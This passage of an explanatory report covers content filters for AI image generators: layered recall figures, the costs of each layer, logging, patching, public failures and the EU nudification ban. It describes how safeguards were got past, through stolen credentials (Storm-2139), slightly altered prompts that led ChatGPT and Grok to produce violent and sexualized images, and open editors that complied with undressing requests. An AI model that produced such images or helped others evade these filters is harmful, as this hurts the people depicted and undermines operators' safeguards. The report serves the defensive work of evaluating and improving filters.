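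If the checks failed independently, the combined figure would be $1 - 0.228 \times 0.127 = 0.971$ for the ordinary mode and $1 - 0.522 \times 0.231 = 0.880$ for the thinking mode. The real figures are 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points lower, respectively.

Chance could explain those gaps. If the layers were independent, a gap as large as the one in the ordinary mode would occur about one time in 20, and the gap in the thinking mode is well within what chance would produce. Grader errors could also make the layers look more alike than they are. If the grader wrongly marked a harmless picture as prohibited, both layers might correctly pass it, and the test would count that as a shared miss.

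The 8.8 percent of pictures that only the prompt layer caught is a small share of the total, but it is most of what would otherwise have reached users. The prompt layer reduced the number of pictures that got through from 87 of 685 to 27, a drop of 69 percent. In the thinking mode, it reduced the number from 107 to 58, or by 46 percent. A text filter that misses more than half of all violations can therefore still catch nearly half of those the image check misses.

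The image layer made a larger difference than the prompt layer. Adding it to the prompt layer cut the failures from 156 to 27 in the ordinary mode and from 242 to 58 in the thinking mode. Judging by these figures, a company that could use only one of OpenAI's two layers would keep more prohibited pictures from users with the image check.

The thinking mode also shows why a layer's recall can't be assumed to hold in another system. Because that mode makes many hostile requests safe, only 6.7 percent of attempts produced a prohibited picture before filtering. If the two filtering layers had still caught 96.1 percent of those pictures, about 2.6 per 1,000 attempts would have got through, but 8.4 did, almost the same as the ordinary mode's 8.7. The model's training had probably already dealt with the easier requests, most of which the filters would also have caught, so the remaining violations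 were harder for the filters to recognize.

All these figures come from a test in which OpenAI wrote the prompts, chose the grader and ran its own safeguards. The prompts were also fixed in advance. The combined recall could be much lower against an attacker who kept adjusting a prompt until it passed both layers.

### Images 2.5 and 2.6

Images 2.5 introduced the language-model checks on requests in September 2026 and came in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI's hostile prompts got a prohibited picture through to the user 1.09 percent of the time with Sunburst and 1.41 percent with Flare, compared with 1.64 percent with Images 2.0.

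OpenAI ran the same prompts on every version and used a statistical test based only on the prompts whose outcome changed. Neither difference was statistically significant. The new versions may be safer, and a drop from 1.64 to 1.09 percent would be a useful improvement, but failures were too rare for the test to detect it.

The results for separate categories rest on even fewer failures:

| Category | Sunburst: unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0: unsafe picture shown | Sunburst: request blocked |
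|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 2.07% | 89.1% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 11.9% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 2.56% | 15.4% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 2.45% | 10.2% |

The figures for sexual content are consistent with failures falling from four to one in a test of 193 prompts. The figures for extremism are consistent with a fall from one failure to none in a test of 39 prompts. These counts are too small to show that either category improved.

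The share of blocked requests is more informative. Safeguards stopped 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, and only 10.4 percent gave a safe picture. Of the prompts about hate, 87.7 percent gave a safe picture, so the safeguards had little to stop. Keeping out sexual content therefore depends much more on the filters, and a fault in them would probably show there first. The card doesn't list the requests blocked by the prompt and image layers separately, so it doesn't show how much the new language-model checks contributed.

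Comparing the two cards directly would be misleading. Images 2.0 let through 0.87 percent in the ordinary mode in April, but 1.64 percent when OpenAI used it as the baseline in September. Changes in the test prompts, the grader or the safeguards could explain the difference. Comparing April's 0.87 percent with Sunburst's 1.09 percent could make the newer model seem less safe, although it did better than Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

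OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, covering safety evaluations and safeguards. The new version can make short animations, so the image check also has to catch series of individually harmless frames that together show something prohibited.

### What each layer costs

The layers differ in how much computing they need, how long they delay honest users, and what has already been generated when they run.

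| Layer | Extra computing | Extra wait for an honest user | What exists when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Very little for a classifier, more for a guard model | Before generation starts | Only the prompt |
| Edited image model | Training once, then none | None | No prohibited picture, if the edit works |
| Steering | About half as much again per picture | Longer generation | No prohibited picture, if steering works |
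| Early detector | A small check, plus the first steps of refused pictures | Little or none | An unfinished picture |
| Repair of a region | Finding and redrawing the region | Only when it repairs something | Part of a prohibited picture |
| Image check | A full check, plus the whole generation of refused pictures | After generation ends | A finished picture |

Text filters save less money than one might expect by stopping pictures that a later check would refuse, although people often defend them on this ground. In the earlier example of a large service, with one prohibited request in 1,000 and 1 percent false alarms, the filter refused about 11 of every 1,000 requests. The fastest version of Images 2.6 takes as little as six seconds per picture, according to OpenAI. At that speed, the refusals save about 66 seconds of generation per 1,000 requests. If computing time costs the same for the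 filter as for the generator, the filter must take less than 0.066 seconds per prompt to save money.

Latent Guard takes about a thousandth of a second, so it would easily save more time than it uses. The language model in the same test took 0.38 seconds, nearly six times what it would save. About ten of the 11 refusals would also be mistakes, so most of the saving would come from turning honest users away. A company that uses a guard model should therefore justify it by the prohibited pictures it prevents.

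As image generation gets faster, checks take up a larger share of the wait. A half-second image check adds about 8 percent to the wait for a picture that takes six seconds to generate, but would add 50 percent if generation took one second.

Live video leaves no time to check the output before the user sees it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes video generators, prepared for models that stream video as they produce it. Runway checks the user's input before generation and then sends frames to a safety model while the video plays. Each review takes less than half a second on average, so prohibited content may be visible for a moment before the stream stops. Runway checks the whole video again before anyone can download or share it.

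In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content. Borderline requests were more likely to pass, and they sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. McDowell gives no rates, but a streaming service depends more on its input filter than a service that can hold back a finished picture, because a missed prompt can expose the user to prohibited content even when the later check works as designed.

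For most categories, a picture that the image check stops has done little harm, because it never reaches the user. Sexual images of children are the clearest exception. Possessing them is a crime in most places, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. An image check can keep such a picture from the user, but only after the company's own system has made it.

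On November 16, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier for this material with a model card describing its evaluation and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card because platforms had depended on very few classifiers, whose makers published little about how well they worked. A better classifier helps at the last layer, but a company still has good reason to make the text filter very strict for this category, so that fewer prohibited pictures are generated.

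## Running the filter after launch

After launch, a company can see the prompts people write, including wordings its staff didn't think to test. It needs a log to learn from them. For each request, the umbrella service would record the prompt, the text filter's score, the versions of the filter and the policy, and the result of every check. Without the version numbers, staff investigating a complaint in December can't tell whether the fault still exists or someone fixed it in October.

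A log that contains only refusals leaves out the filter's misses, so the service should also record what happened to the prompts that passed.

| Text filter | Image check | What staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Didn't run | Either a violation or an honest user, so a person has to look |
| Passed | Refused | Probably a miss by the text filter |
| Passed | Passed | Usually a harmless picture, sometimes one that both checks missed |

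Cases in the second row are the cheapest source of new training examples. When the commuter's prompt passes the filter with a score of 0.35 and the image check then finds an umbrella, the service gets a labeled example of a prompt the filter missed, without paying anyone to search for one.

Prohibited pictures that pass both checks are harder to find, because nothing marks them. Staff can check a random sample of delivered pictures, but if one in 10,000 is prohibited, a reviewer who spends five seconds on each will need about 14 hours on average to find one. The service can save time by sampling more heavily from prompts that scored just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate.

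### When refusals point to a person

Repeated refusals may mean that someone is probing the filter. Suppose a million people each send the umbrella service 100 prompts in a week, and the filter wrongly refuses 1 percent of honest prompts. Suppose also that 1,000 of these people persistently try to get umbrellas, and 900 of them get at least five refusals. If wrong refusals were random, about 3,400 honest users would also get at least five. A rule that suspended everyone at five refusals would suspend nearly four honest users for each real offender.

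If the limit is raised to ten, the same calculation predicts less than one honest suspension in the whole million, but the real number could be higher because wrong refusals don't fall at random. An honest user who wants an umbrella pine may keep rewording a prompt that the filter misjudges.

The prompts are better evidence of intent than the count. A user who wants a tree keeps asking for one, while someone probing the filter keeps rewording a request for the same prohibited picture. If several of those wordings pass and the image check finds an umbrella each time, the user is probably doing it on purpose. The service can use the count to choose accounts for review and suspend an account only after a person has read its prompts.

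Suspension does little against people who open another account, or against attackers who prepare their prompts elsewhere, as in *Mind the Gap*.

### What to tell a refused user

Adobe did not tell users which word caused a refusal, while Midjourney did. Services have other options, because some kinds of information help honest users much more than attackers, and others do the reverse.

A user who is refused a picture of an umbrella pine needs to know that the service took the request to be for an umbrella. They can then ask for a stone pine instead, or object to the refusal. An attacker learns little from the same message because they already know what their prompt was for. Naming the word that triggered the refusal helps both groups. A numerical score mainly helps the attacker, because it shows whether each new wording came closer to passing, even when all of them fail. Developers who build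 on a service such as Google's Imagen have a legitimate use for scores, but a company that offers them should expect some customers to use them to probe the filter.

Even when a service refuses a prompt without giving a reason, the user learns that one wording failed. Villa and colleagues also inferred part of DALL·E 2's structure from how long its refusals took. A service can delay its fastest refusals so that all refusals take about the same time. Rewriting the prompt without telling the user reveals less about the filter, but an honest user won't know why the image differs from what they asked for.

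For most categories, a sensible refusal message names the rule, leaves out the word that triggered the filter and the filter's score, and lets the user object. Staff can turn justified objections into labeled examples of false alarms. A company may want to say less about its most serious categories, because it has more reason to frustrate attackers there and fewer honest users to help.

### Reports, patches and new tests

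An outside report usually describes one prompt and one bad picture. Staff should try the prompt many times before dismissing the report, because the result depends on the random seed. A prompt that works one time in ten has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

The quickest patch blocks the reported wording, but similar wordings can still get through. A broader patch can block legitimate prompts. For example, if the umbrella service trains its classifier to refuse prompts for dry coats in the rain, it will block the commuter prompt along with prompts for raincoat advertisements.

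Staff can guard against both mistakes by writing many variants of the reported prompt and using only some of them to patch the filter. They then test the patched filter on the remaining variants, the older hostile prompts, and a set of legitimate prompts that includes some resembling hostile ones. Even if the filter does well on these tests, a persistent user may still get past it by trying new variants.

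The same tests are worth repeating when the company replaces its image model, since a filter reused with the new model keeps its old flaws. OpenAI, for example, built the safeguards for Images 2.0 on those for Images 1.5 and added others for the new model's abilities.

### Failures that became public

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. News reports linked them to Microsoft Designer, a design app with an image generator. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the pictures and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened its text filtering as a precaution. Failing to reproduce a picture is weak evidence that the system didn't make it, for the reason just given. A service that keeps a digital fingerprint of each picture it delivers can instead check whether a circulating picture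 came from its system, unless someone has altered the picture too much.

Microsoft's next public case concerned stolen access. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they belonged to a network the company calls Storm-2139. Members allegedly collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter accounts with AI services, altered what those services could do, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited pictures, including intimate images of celebrities. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) points out that safeguards of this kind depend on technical and legal enforcement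 working together.

Suspending accounts works less well against groups like Storm-2139, which used stolen customer credentials. If the operator suspends the account that sent the prompts, the customer loses access and the thief moves to the next set of stolen credentials. The operator also has to look for signs of theft, such as sudden requests for pictures of celebrities from a business account.

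The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft describes the result as a powerful deterrent and cites the reaction in the group's channels, where members blamed one another and some posted personal details of the company's lawyers. This reaction shows that the lawsuit alarmed them, but Microsoft would have to publish counts of misuse from before and after the seizure to show how much stopped. The company handled the evidence carefully, keeping the prompts and pictures out of its court filings so that they would not spread further.

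In December 2025, Wired reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, often without the women's consent (summarized in Mwende, 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*). Users traded techniques on Reddit, where one posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to alter it. In limited tests, Wired made such images with basic requests in English.

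Reddit removed the request and the altered picture, and banned the forum where they had appeared. Google pointed to its policy against sexually explicit content. OpenAI said it had loosened some safeguards earlier that year for adult bodies in nonsexual situations. It also said it prohibited altering another person's likeness without consent and took action against users who made explicit deepfakes, including banning their accounts.

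The two companies' answers show why this case is hard for a filter. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't explicit, and the edit would be harmless if she had asked for it herself. It is a violation because she didn't consent, and neither the prompt nor the finished picture shows whether she did. A company could refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, but it would then also refuse people editing pictures of themselves.

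The next failure involved a prompt that named no prohibited subject. In June 2026, the security company Mindgard told the BBC that after it slightly altered a widely shared joke prompt, ChatGPT responded with graphic violence and sexualized pictures. The BBC reviewed several of the pictures, including one of a dead young woman covered in blood. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* republished the story.

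Mindgard had first alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, and say they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced additional safeguards against that type of prompt. Mindgard said further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures.

Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity about such failures. The BBC looked at the pictures, so it is hard to doubt that the failure happened, but the claim that the patches failed rests largely on Mindgard's word. The story also gives no success rates. If the first version of the prompt worked nine times in ten and the altered versions worked one time in fifty, Mindgard could truthfully say it had got around the patch, even though the patch was a large improvement.

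The text filter had little evidence to detect in this case, because the prompt's wording was innocent and the model added the gore. The image check, which is the last layer, had access to the finished picture and should have blocked it. Blocking the prompt doesn't fix that failure, so a company that receives such a report should first ask why the image check failed to block the picture.

In July, Mindgard reported that the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes a prompt with no explicit request for such images. Mindgard supplied a video of the prompt working over the previous weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

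Both accounts can be right if the prompt works only occasionally. SpaceXAI could have resolved the disagreement by checking its logs, but it did not respond to Axios. Its terms of service warn users that suggestive or coarse input may lead to sexual or violent output. That warning is a poor defense here because the prompt was neither suggestive nor coarse.

### Image editors without a filter

All these companies could at least change their services after a report. In July 2026, AI Forensics, an organization that investigates online platforms, tested image editors that anyone can download from Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models. Many also run there as Spaces, small apps used through a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that seven of nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces complied with an undisguised request to undress a person in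 a photograph. To limit harm, the researchers used a picture of someone who doesn't exist.

Only 3 percent of the Spaces the researchers audited showed any sign of moderating the output. AI Forensics also monitored what people asked for and found that 73 percent of requests were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent (about 61 percent of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person.

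With so many violations, even a mediocre text filter would be very precise. In the earlier example of a large service, a filter with a 1 percent false-alarm rate was right in only about 8 percent of its refusals. Here, the same filter would be right in about 99 percent of them. The monitored requests may not represent every image editor, but an app with traffic like this has little reason to worry about refusing honest users.

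Others have adapted open models to generate images of particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* identified almost 35,000 of these variants available for download, most of them on the site Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the variants targeted women. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users took models that Civitai had deleted and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of communications told Transformer, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and encouraged people to report it.

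In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce intimate pictures of a person, and ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces. It found apps that could. A platform could run a similar test before promoting an app to its users, rather than only waiting for reports.

For a company that guards only its own service, a lower rate of prohibited pictures doesn't measure harm prevented in the world. Some of the people it refuses will go to an unfiltered editor, but others evidently won't. Storm-2139's customers paid for illicit access to commercial services when free models were available, and the Reddit users in Wired's report traded tips about Google's chatbot. They may have found these services more convenient or preferred their pictures. A good filter on a popular service therefore still prevents some harm, but nobody has measured how much, and the amount probably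 differs between casual and determined users.

### What EU law now requires

On December 2, 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The latter are often called "nudification" systems. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the ban with global outrage earlier in the year over nonconsensual nudes made with Grok.

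The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. They apply to a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, in two situations. In the first, making such material is the system's intended purpose. The second can apply to an ordinary image generator, and it has two parts:

1. The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
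2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

A general image generator that can draw realistic people will often meet the first part, so its provider's position depends on the second. The regulation's introductory text lists measures a provider could use, but doesn't require any particular one. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts while the service runs, classifying and filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, also gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

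The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, including when users circumvent them in foreseeable ways. The European Union sets no maximum failure rate, so a company can't know in advance whether one failure in 100 hostile prompts is good enough. It still needs evidence, most obviously test results from before and after each patch. A service that relied only on a word list would struggle to defend it as the state of the art, because such lists have missed many plain requests in tests.

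Correcting reported misuse is part of the legal test, so leaving reports unread is a legal risk as well as a practical one. If Mindgard's report in May had concerned nude pictures of a real person, and the ban had applied by then, an automated reply without an effective fix would have been hard to defend. The duty is lighter for companies with less control. Corrective measures have to be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, and the text gives open-source releases as an example. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version but can't patch the copies that people already have. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also be expected to track misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Privacy law covers the logs described above, which can hold very personal requests.

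The ban is narrower than many companies' policies. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, but not cartoonish pictures or partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. Most of the bikini pictures in Wired's report seem to fall outside the ban, so a filter based on it alone would let them through, although other laws may apply to them.

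Trying to make a system produce sexual images of children could be a crime, even when the purpose is to test the filter. The regulation allows legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defense for it. A company therefore needs legal advice in each country before its staff run such a test.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading through their services. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that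 people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. One day is too short to judge enforcement. The Commission is taking comments until January 8, 2027, on draft guidelines that explain how the bans apply.
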